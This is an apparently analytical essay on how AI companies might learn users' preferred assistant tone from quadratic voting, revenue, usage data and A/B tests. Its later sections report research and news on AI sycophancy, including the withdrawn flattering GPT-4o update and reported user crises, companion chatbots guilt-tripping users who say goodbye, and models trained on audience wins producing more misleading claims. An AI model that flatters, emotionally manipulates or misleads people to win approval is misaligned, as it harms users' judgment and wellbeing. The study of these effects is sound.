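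Suppose a novelist would gain $600 if blunt criticism became the default, and thinks each vote she buys raises the chance of this by one percentage point. Each vote is then worth $6 to her. Her first vote costs $1, the second costs another $3, the third another $5, and a fourth would cost another $7, so she buys three. A hobbyist who would gain $200 from a gentle default values each vote at $2. He buys only one, because a second would cost another $3. The novelist has three times as much at stake and buys three times as many votes.

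In general, someone who would gain b dollars and thinks each vote changes the chance of winning by q buys votes until the cost of a little more voting, 2n, equals its benefit, q × b. That gives

n = q × b / 2,

so if q is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to stakes. No other pricing rule has this property, according to Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*. If every vote cost $1, for instance, both the novelist and the hobbyist would keep buying for as long as a vote was worth more than a dollar to them, and the totals would say little about how much each had at stake.

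Lalley and Weyl proved that under quadratic voting, the share of the possible total value that a group loses by choosing the wrong option shrinks toward zero as the number of voters grows. The proof assumes that there are two options and that voters choose independently, each maximizing their expected benefit minus their payment. It also assumes that each voter knows what the decision is worth to them in money and how such values are distributed, but not what it is worth to anyone else.

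Even in this model, voters don't all have quite the same influence. If most people lean one way, a voter with an extreme preference for the other side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to single-handedly reverse the result. Lalley and Weyl show that in large groups such voters are too rare to spoil the outcome.

The predicted behavior is strange, though. When opinion leans one way, an ordinary voter in an electorate of a million should buy about a millionth of a vote, because the vote is so unlikely to affect the result. Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, doubt that people would follow such refined strategies, and expect social and psychological forces to decide how they vote. For example, a user who likes to think of himself as thick-skinned might buy three votes for bluntness to express that self-image.

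### Paying in money or in credits

Even if everyone voted as the theory predicts, quadratic voting with dollars would measure willingness to pay, so wealth would affect the result as it does with any other dollar bid. Suppose each of the 40 users who want blunt criticism buys four votes and each of the 60 who want gentle criticism buys one. Blunt criticism wins by 160 votes to 60, even if the 40 users care no more than the 60 and just have more money.

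The losers can get some compensation. Goeree and Zhang's *One Man, One Bid* proposes a version in which each voter receives the average of what the others paid. The 100 users pay $700 in total, so each gets back about $7. The sixty who lose the vote each get back about $6 more than they paid, while the forty who win each pay about $9 after the refund. The vote thus provides a kind of compensation that Weitzman said people almost never receive.

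Another way to deal with unequal wealth is to replace dollars with equal credits. The company could give every user 100 credits to spend on a ballot with several questions, still charging n² credits for n votes on a question. RadicalxChange promotes this method, and its page *Quadratic Voting* compares the credits to a fixed amount of "voice," so somebody who shouts about one issue has less left for the others.

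Suppose a ballot asks about blunt criticism and short replies, and a novelist's stakes in the two questions are 6 and 8. If her votes are equally likely to matter on both, her best choice is to cast 6 votes for bluntness and 8 for short replies, which uses 36 + 64 = 100 credits. A hobbyist with stakes of 0.6 and 0.8 should cast the same votes, even though he cares a tenth as much about both questions. Equal credits show which questions matter most to each person, while giving everyone's concerns the same total weight. That may be fair, as giving everyone one vote may be, but the company hasn't measured who cares more.

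The choice of questions also affects the result. Suppose the company adds a third question in which the novelist has a stake of 24, such as whether the assistant should keep her manuscripts private. She should put about 9.2 votes there, which reduces her votes for bluntness from 6 to 2.3 even though she wants blunt criticism as much as before. A company that wanted a gentle default could therefore weaken its opponents by adding questions they care about more than bluntness.

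### What happens when people try it

In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House used quadratic voting to rank bills competing for limited money in the state budget. Each legislator had 100 tokens, and an equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes. The vote showed that busy people could use the method for a real decision, but not whether the ranking was accurate, since nobody knew how strongly the legislators really felt.

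Survey experiments have tried to check people's answers against what they do. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, asked about 3,200 American voters for their views on ten policies, such as a higher minimum wage. One group used a seven-point scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor", another spent 100 credits on votes, and a third did both. People using credits revised their votes on about 35% of the policies, compared with 8% for people using the scale.

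Afterwards, participants could ask for information on how to take action on each issue. Strong supporters asked at about the same rate under both methods, in about 42% of cases on the scale and 43% with credits. But the scale had only one top category, while votes captured finer differences: people who cast six or more votes for a policy were more likely to ask than those who cast three. Asking for information is a weak test, because it takes almost no effort. The company that designed both surveys also had an interest in the result, since it was a startup founded to commercialize quadratic voting, as its founders disclose in *Voting Squared* (2015).

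Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, ran a harder test. They surveyed 3,551 Americans in 2018 and assigned each one to one of three ways of stating their views: a rating scale, the same scale plus a question about each issue's personal importance, or 100 credits to spend across the issues. Participants then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize to donate to groups on either side of the gun control and immigration debates. The researchers drew 40 winners and paid out the money. Some participants could later write to senators about abortion and the minimum wage.

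Credits predicted donations significantly better than the plain scale. In the follow-up tasks, which fewer people completed, answers given in credits were at least twice as strongly related to behavior as answers on the scale. The importance question helped less, improving on the plain scale by at most 50% and never by a statistically significant amount. But Cavaillé and colleagues couldn't rule out that it did as well as credits in the follow-up tasks. A company might get much of the benefit by asking users one more question, without having to explain the squaring rule for credits.

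Neither experiment tried credits at a flat price per vote, so their results can't separate the effect of the squared price from that of a limited budget. Credits also put some people off. In the later study, 6% of those assigned to credits dropped out, compared with 1% for the other methods. In the earlier one, participants rated the experience of using credits slightly lower. Quarfoot and colleagues suspected that some people spent leftover credits on issues they had no real view about. Cavaillé and colleagues warn that two people who each spend 9 credits on an issue may not care about it equally.

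### Extra accounts and traded votes

Participants in these surveys had nothing to gain from cheating. If the result decided how an assistant behaved, some users would have a reason to open extra accounts. Ten votes cost 100 credits from one account, but only 25 when split evenly across four, because each account pays 6.25 credits for 2.5 votes. Splitting n votes evenly across k accounts costs n²/k credits, so somebody with enough accounts can avoid almost all of the increase in price. If every new account comes with 100 credits, the four accounts can cast 40 votes on one question.

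Voters can get a similar advantage by cooperating. Suppose Ana cares only about bluntness and Ben only about short replies. If they vote separately, each casts 10 votes for their own cause. If they agree to split their credits, with each spending 50 on bluntness and 50 on short replies, each casts about 7.1 votes per cause, and each cause gets about 14.1 votes in total. Legislators trade votes too, but here the squared price itself rewards spreading support across a group. A well-organized online community could outvote a larger number of users who don't coordinate.

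Companies could check identities, although some users would rather stay anonymous. Restricting the vote to paid accounts would make fake accounts more expensive, but then anyone with an extra $20 a month could buy another 100 credits, so wealth would count again.

### Bids, ballots and usage caps for AI

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Paul Duetting and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction in which bidders influence what an AI model writes. Its main example is an advertisement that several companies share. Each bidder has its own language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The auction combines these probabilities, giving more influence to higher bids, then picks a token and repeats the process. One simple version averages the probabilities, weighted by the bids. If an airline bids $2 and its model gives the word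 "flight" a 60% chance, while a hotel bids $1 and its model gives it 15%, the combined chance is (2 × 60% + 1 × 15%) / 3, or 45%. Duetting and colleagues show that if a higher bid always brings the output closer to what the bidder wants, the auction can charge prices similar to those in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

When bids are in dollars, this measures advertisers' willingness to pay. The same arithmetic would work with credits if bidders had something else to spend them on. If credits could buy only one advertisement, everyone would bid all they had, and the bids wouldn't show how much each bidder wanted it. Food banks' bids are informative because a share spent on cereal today can't buy pasta tomorrow.

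A ballot with equal credits would suit a shared default better. In the Pell Grant example, suppose 10 of 100 students badly need to know about the grant, and the other 90 would slightly prefer that the chatbot talk about something else. If the ten spend all 100 of their credits each, they cast 10 votes each, or 100 in total. If the ninety spend 1 credit each, they cast 90 votes in total, so the chatbot mentions the grant, and the ten haven't spent any money. But a student who has never heard of the grant won't spend credits on hearing about it. People asking for advice often don't know what they are missing, unlike food banks, which know what is in their own warehouses.

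The company would also have to decide who gets credits and how many. Feeding America could begin with poverty figures, but its committee couldn't agree on how to measure the food each food bank got from elsewhere. It settled for a 10% tax on food banks that sold their surplus, reasoning that sellers probably had more than enough. An AI company knows less about its users' needs than Feeding America knows about its members'. Equal credits would be simpler, but they would give someone who opens the assistant twice a year as much say as a novelist who uses it every day.

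Many AI companies already give subscribers a crude equal budget by capping how much they can use an assistant over a few hours or a week. Under a cap of 100 messages a week, a user who sends 70 chapters for criticism has 30 messages left for everything else, so her choices show something about what she values most. But this works only for people who come close to the cap. Everyone else gives up nothing by sending another message, and a trivial question uses as much of the allowance as an urgent one.

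A company could follow the Choice System by giving users equal weekly credits, charging more credits at busy times and letting people save what they don't spend. A student could then save credits in a quiet week and use them the night before a thesis is due. Usage caps usually reset without carrying over what is unused, and subscribers who pay $200 a month get higher caps than those who pay $20.

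## What do an AI company's revenue and usage figures record?

Few AI companies give their users credits to bid with, so a company deciding how blunt its assistant should be mostly has to rely on sales and usage figures. These show how many people pay and how much, but rarely what they are paying for. Much of the money also comes from someone other than the user.

### Who pays

In December 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reported more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users. That is roughly one paying subscriber for every twelve weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. The subscribers include people on business plans, but OpenAI hasn't said how many. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that the weekly count can include someone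 with several accounts or devices more than once, so the share of people who pay may be somewhat higher.

Consumers supplied about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in October 2024 (Gulf News, *OpenAI CFO says 75 per cent of its revenue comes from paying*), but by the third quarter of 2026 businesses supplied more than half (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*).

Anthropic, which makes Claude, depends even less on people who pay a monthly fee. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor profile that draws on the company's stock market filing, reports that 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and together they supplied 74% of that year's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. On average, a large customer spent roughly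 $2.2 million and a small one roughly $230, so if Anthropic weighted customers only by revenue, one large customer would count as much as about 9,600 small ones.

Some income comes from people who never use the assistant. OpenAI has tested advertisements in ChatGPT's free and "Go" plans, and it forecast that an $8 plan with advertisements would raise its consumer subscribers to 122 million in 2026 (Muppidi, *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*). Meta plans to fund Muse, its free AI agent, by taking a cut of transactions (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). Rijo (2026) found no sign in Anthropic's filing that the company intends to sell advertising (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

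Even the totals depend on accounting methods. In September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, its current pace of sales extended over a year, had reached almost $70 billion. In November OpenAI told investors that the annualized figure at the end of September was about $50 billion, and Blake attributes part of the difference to accounting. OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything its cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, is therefore weak evidence about which company's assistant people want more, and even weaker evidence about which assistant's manners they prefer.

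### What a payment can show

A subscriber on a $20-a-month plan pays the same whether she opens the assistant once a week or fifty times a day. Her payment shows only that the whole package is worth at least $20 a month to her. Higher-priced plans reveal a bit more. Claude's plans cost up to $200 a month, and OpenAI announced a $500 plan in September 2026, according to *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026). But people mostly upgrade to get more usage or stronger models.

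AI companies have a commercial reason to sell such uninformative plans. TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026) describes research by the economist Alex Smolin and two coauthors on how to price access to language models when the seller can't see how buyers divide their use among tasks. They found that a single number, the user's overall demand for computing capacity, can often replace information about each task. The seller can then offer a few plans of different sizes and let users pick. This is convenient for billing, but a novelist and a programmer with the same overall demand will buy the same plan, and the company can't tell from its income that one wants harsh notes and the other wants a bug fixed.

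Usage charges rise with the amount of text, not with its value. Software developers who build on Claude Opus 5.5 pay $20 per million tokens of text it writes. If a blunt critique takes 200 tokens and a gentle one takes 500, the blunt critique brings in 0.4 cents and the gentle one brings in a full cent, even if writers find them equally useful. Revenue can also fall when customers get a better deal. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic told investors Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with the previous version. Anthropic also estimated that price cuts had lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

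Another reason developers' spending is a poor guide to the default tone is that developers can override it. Someone who builds an editing app on Claude can instruct the model to be harsh with everyone. The developer will learn from the app's sales whether writers like this, but Anthropic sees only what the developer spends on tokens.

When an employer pays, the buyer and the user may want different things. The consulting firm Deloitte, for example, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. A firm may want its assistant to point out every weak argument in a report before a client does, while the junior analyst who wrote it would prefer gentler criticism. The contract reflects the firm's wishes. The analyst can use the assistant less, but she can't cancel it, and when she uses it more she spends her employer's money. Programmers' preferences may also count for more than analysts',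 since enterprise users of Claude who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average.

A free plan has no price, so its usage figures can't measure willingness to pay. A return visit shows that the assistant was worth some of the user's time. If the plan carries advertisements, the revenue from them reflects what the user's attention is worth to advertisers. A hobbyist who gets warm praise and chats for an hour could see more advertisements than one who gets three blunt sentences and goes back to writing, and the company would earn more from the first even if the assistant served the second better. If the company instead took a commission on transactions, its revenue would give more weight to users who buy more.

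Some revenue comes from uses the company forbids. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A company that took all revenue as guidance would have to count those payments as reasons to loosen its rules.

Another problem with all these kinds of payment is that one price covers a bundle of abilities and manners. Suppose the novelist values the assistant's skill at spotting contradictions in a plot at $40 a month, but its gentle tone annoys her enough to lower that by $12. The package is still worth $28 to her, so she pays the $20. Her payment doesn't record the annoyance, and a manager who likes the gentle tone may credit it for the sale.

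Changes in total revenue are no easier to interpret. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the recovery to better models, large price cuts and a greater focus on agents that help customers automate work. Annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through November (*OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, EconoTimes, 2026). If OpenAI had made ChatGPT slightly blunter during that time, nobody could have identified the effect from these totals.

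### Tying a signal to one behavior

To learn how bluntness affects subscribers, the company has to change only the assistant's tone. An *A/B test* does this by giving different versions of a product to different users and comparing what they do. Suppose the company randomly gives half of 200,000 subscribers the blunt assistant and half the gentle one. Over the next month, 5.3% of the blunt group and 5.0% of the gentle group cancel. Chance would rarely produce such a gap between groups this large, so bluntness probably caused about 300 extra cancellations, which cost the company $6,000 a month.

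That is far better evidence than a change in total revenue. But the test counts only people whose decision to stay depends on tone, and they may differ from other subscribers. For example, 100 subscribers might each pay $20 a month. Ten of them would pay at most $21 for the gentle assistant and $19 for the blunt one. The other 90 would pay up to $60 for the gentle one and $90 for the blunt one.

| | Gentle default | Blunt default |
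|---|---|---|
| Subscribers at $20 | 100 | 90 |
| Monthly revenue | $2,000 | $1,800 |
| Most that subscribers would pay in total | $5,610 | $8,100 |

The blunt default loses the company 10% of its revenue, so the gentle one does better in the test. Bluntness is worth an extra $30 a month to each of the 90, but they would stay either way, so their preference doesn't affect the result. The economist Michael Spence analyzed this problem in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A seller choosing a product's quality responds to the buyers who are close to leaving, while the total benefit depends on all buyers. Comparing two defaults at the same price can't show the company what the 90 want, but it could find out by selling the blunt version separately for, say, $25 more, which they would pay.

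Cancellations can be informative even without an experiment if many come just after a change in tone, particularly if departing users say why they are leaving. A person who cancels also gives up something she was using, which makes her complaint more credible than a survey response. But free users have no subscription to cancel and just stop visiting, perhaps for an unrelated reason such as having finished the novel they were writing.

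Many assistants let subscribers choose among several models. If these choices use up a limited allowance, they can show how strongly a subscriber prefers one model to another. TSE notes that a question to Claude Opus may consume a subscriber's allowance several times faster than one to Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model. A novelist who sends her opening chapter to Opus therefore gives up several answers from Sonnet, much as a food bank that bids for cereal gives up pasta. But she may not be choosing Opus for its manner, since models also differ in speed and skill. A tone setting within one model gives better evidence of which manner people prefer, though only for the users who adjust it.

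### Value that never becomes revenue

*Consumer surplus* is the difference between the most that buyers would pay and what they do pay. A lawyer who would pay $200 for a $20 subscription has a surplus of $180. In the table, total consumer surplus is $3,610 with the gentle default and $6,300 with the blunt one, although revenue is lower with the blunt one.

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated this surplus for the United States in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. In their online experiments, people chose between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for a sum of money. Varying the sum shows how many people would give it up at each price, which gives a demand curve even for a free product. The average user needed about $98 to go without it for a month. Multiplied by 12 months and an estimated 82 million adult users, this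 comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024, while the largest AI companies earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the country that year. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the annual surplus at $172 billion by early 2026.

People usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so $98 probably overstates willingness to pay. A poorer user may also accept less because she needs the money, not because she values the assistant less. Even if the true surplus were half the estimate, revenue would still be only a small part of the value buyers thought they were getting.

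The $98 is the value of having any generative AI at all. Someone who would demand $98 to give up every assistant might demand only $5 to give up one of them, since another would do nearly as well, and 50 cents to give up its tone. A company could adapt the method to measure that last amount by offering randomly chosen users different discounts on next month's bill for switching to the other tone, and seeing how large a discount each needs. The offers would be real, and they would go to the people affected, including the 90 subscribers whom the A/B test couldn't detect.

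### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, was close to a natural test of preference intensity. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for its people-pleasing style. An April 2025 update made it flatter users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Users, some of whom had become attached to the model, protested strongly, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on February 13, explaining that the vast majority of usage had moved to a newer model and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

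The 0.1% of ChatGPT's users who chose GPT-4o is still a lot of people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in late February, so the figure could represent as many as 900,000, or fewer if OpenAI was counting only the people who used ChatGPT on a given day. The share was low partly because free users couldn't select the model, and 900,000 would be 1.8% of the roughly 50 million consumers who subscribed at the time. A count of daily choices also gives the same weight to somebody who picked GPT-4o out of habit as to somebody who would have been distraught without it.

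Payments were a limited measure of how much users valued GPT-4o, even though only paying users could have it. OpenAI never priced the model separately within ChatGPT. A subscriber on the $20 plan paid the same whether she talked to it every night or never selected it, and anyone who subscribed to get it back also bought everything else in the plan. OpenAI's announcement cites feedback and usage but gives no figures for cancellations or new subscriptions connected with the model.

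The protests did show how strongly some users felt, and why. OpenAI said that some subscribers had needed more time to move important uses, such as coming up with creative ideas, and had preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. It said this feedback helped shape the personality of its next two models and led it to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Its developers could not have learned from usage counts alone that they should build a control for warmth. But protests, like written complaints, don't reliably show how many people feel the same. A user can also be strongly attached to a model because it flatters her, so the strength of the protest doesn't show that the model was good for the people who wanted it back.

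Suppose that retiring GPT-4o, which one user in a thousand still chose, freed computing power and staff time worth one cent a month to each of the other 999. Their total gain would be about $10 a month, so keeping the model would have been better only if the remaining user lost more than that by switching to its replacement. The 0.1% figure doesn't measure that loss, though the protests suggest that some people would have lost far more than $10. OpenAI could have tested this by offering GPT-4o for an extra $10 a month. It did leave the model available to developers for the time being, so a devoted user with some technical skill could still pay for it by the token.

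### Reading a statistic

An AI company that follows revenue adds up payments from millions of users and then chooses one tone for all of them, without knowing their individual circumstances, such as who has a draft due the next morning. The original case for following revenue compared the company to Hayek's cannery, but the cannery owner uses the price of tin to decide how much to use in his own cannery, whose circumstances he knows. A quarterly revenue of $10 billion is the kind of statistic Hayek objected to, because it combines payments from novelists, programmers, consulting firms and people who forgot to cancel their subscriptions.

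AI companies use some prices the way Hayek described. Claude Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. A developer will save Fable for tasks that justify the extra cost, and nobody at Anthropic needs to know which tasks those are. This works because computing power is scarce and the developer makes the decision. A blunt sentence costs no more to produce than a gentle one of the same length, so tone has no separate price for users to respond to.

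Defenders of revenue can reply that shoe manufacturers also choose styles from sales figures, and this doesn't make them central planners. A customer who dislikes one manufacturer's shoes can buy another's. Rival AI companies can likewise try different defaults, and users can choose the company that serves them best, so each default is a guess in Hayek's discovery procedure rather than a decision for society. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and shift work between them as new releases change which performs best. Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish models that customers can modify and run through other providers. A former editor who knows how novelists take criticism could build a harsh writing assistant on one of these models without having to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic that anyone wanted it.

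This reply restores much of the decentralization, but less for tone than for things people shop for deliberately. Ten features with two options each make 1,024 possible assistants, and no market has that many leading ones. A novelist who wants bluntness may have to accept worse help with plots, or leave an assistant that has stored months of notes about her book. If she has never seen blunt criticism from a machine, she may not know to look for it.

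Hayek's version of competition also relies on people abandoning mistaken plans because they lose money. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. Anthropic came much closer to covering its costs, with an operating loss of $567 million. As long as investors are willing to cover losses as large as OpenAI's, a company can keep a default that its customers dislike, or retain those customers by charging them less than the service costs.

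## What happens when AI behavior is tuned to customer demand?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, by training it partly on what users said they liked. The company began reversing the update four days after starting to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how good results led the company to make a bad decision. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

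### An update that tested well

OpenAI trains its models on a score that combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

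The finished model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the same kind of click helped train and evaluate the model. If clicks favored flattery, the test would count flattery as an improvement. OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before launch. Some of the employees who try out each model by hand said this one felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and launched it.

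The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version. Besides flattering people, the withdrawn model had fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also conceded that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users.

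*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes a ChatGPT update known inside the company as HH. Four employees said that users in an A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Return rate had become an important measure of success at the company. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily, but the company gave more weight to the performance figures.

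OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was also too sycophantic, but an older version would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI faced the same problem as a subscriber who puts up with a tone she dislikes because it is bundled with abilities she needs.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases don't establish how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis. But 50 people among hundreds of millions could not noticeably change an average rating or the share of users who return, however much those 50 lost.

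### Coming back without wanting to

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company watches whether users return, since returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is an argument from revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, examines when such arguments fail. It models a person as having a reflective side, which decides whether to open an app, and an impulsive side, which can keep her there.

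In a simplified model of how this affects usage figures, a novelist opens the assistant for one critique, which is worth 10 units to her. Every further message leaves her 1 unit worse off, because on reflection she would rather be writing. After each reply, she has a probability p of feeling an impulse to send another message, and she always acts on it. On average she sends p / (1 − p) extra messages.

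If p is 50%, she sends one extra message and gains 9 units overall. If a more flattering tone raises p to 90%, she sends nine extra messages and gains only 1 unit. At 95%, she sends 19 and loses 9 units, so if she understands her own habits, she stops opening the app. The company sees her usage rise as she benefits less from the assistant, then fall to zero when she quits.

Usage would also climb if the assistant got better and each extra message were worth something to her. The company can't tell the two cases apart by counting messages. It learns more from decisions people make outside the conversation, such as deleting the app, changing a setting or renewing a subscription. This favors prices, because a monthly payment is closer to a considered choice than one more late-night message, unless the user forgot to cancel.

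Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, are a real example. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye. The chatbots answered 37% of 1,200 farewells with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a selfie the user hadn't seen yet.

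In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's engagement after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The same tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A company that measured only time spent would count an angry reply as a success. Participants only stated an intention to quit, however, and this evidence doesn't show that the companies lost subscribers or deliberately trained their chatbots to keep users from leaving.

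### Do people prefer flattery?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's behavior as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. People who got the agreeable version rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it 8–9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

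Another 804 people read about somebody else's conflict and imagined themselves in it. The differences in ratings were similar, and the effects on judgment were larger. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, covers three experiments with 2,405 people. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants called the agreeable and critical versions of the assistant objective equally often. Users can't rate an assistant lower for taking their side if they don't notice it.

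In the live conversations, the alternative to a flattering assistant was one instructed to find fault, so some people may have liked the flattering one only by comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral option. In that study, 500 people talked to an agreeable AI, an impartial one and a challenging one, without labels, and chose which to continue with. The agreeable one received 54.6% of the choices, mainly because people felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So most choices still favored the agreeable AI when a neutral one was available, but a company that made agreement the default would be overriding the choice of almost half its users.

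The evidence of harm is weaker when an agreeable AI is compared with a neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had one conversation with an agreeable AI did not blame the other party more, or consider that party's perspective less, than people who talked with a neutral AI. Part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore reflect a benefit of the critical assistant rather than harm from the agreeable one. Over three weeks, though, people assigned to the agreeable AI became slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people assigned to the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

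*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that customers don't want ever more flattery. In the study, 1,510 Americans faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and for most decisions they then talked to a chatbot. Some chatbots behaved like an ordinary assistant, while others had an extra instruction to make participants feel confident in their leaning. Afterwards, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, knowing that the choice might count.

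People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that difference was only marginally significant. The model mattered more to them, and they chose GPT-5.2 again 5.6 points more often than the older GPT-4o. The ordinary chatbot gave participants more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, it moved their decisions away from that leaning on average, and it made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further toward their initial leaning.

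These findings conflict less than they seem to. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with a deliberately objective one and two that flattered users to different degrees. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective assistant 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, and the ordinary one 4.41 and 4.26. The ordinary assistant's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the flattering ones. Approval thus seems to rise with agreeableness up to roughly the level of today's assistants, then level off or dip. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise suggest that companies may already have found the level users like best. A company that followed ratings would have little reason to make a gentle assistant fawning, but its ratings would fall if it made the assistant blunt.

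Warning users that a chatbot is sycophantic may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but it still swayed them.

### Training to win an audience

A model can also learn directly from whether it beats a competitor. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products, statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about the news. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different personalities, who chose between two messages at a time. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and, in the version shown here, also on the readers' comments. Another AI model checked the results for false or misleading claims.

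| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. The gains with simulated readers extended to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

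However, lying and winning were only loosely linked. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without winning noticeably more often, and Llama's social media posts won more often while becoming more accurate. Most messages in every row were honest. The experiment also ended when a reader made a choice, so nobody received a watch case, found that it wasn't silicone and sent it back. The training therefore rewarded first impressions and left out the returns, bad reviews and lawsuits that make lying expensive for real sellers.

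### What the market's defenders can say

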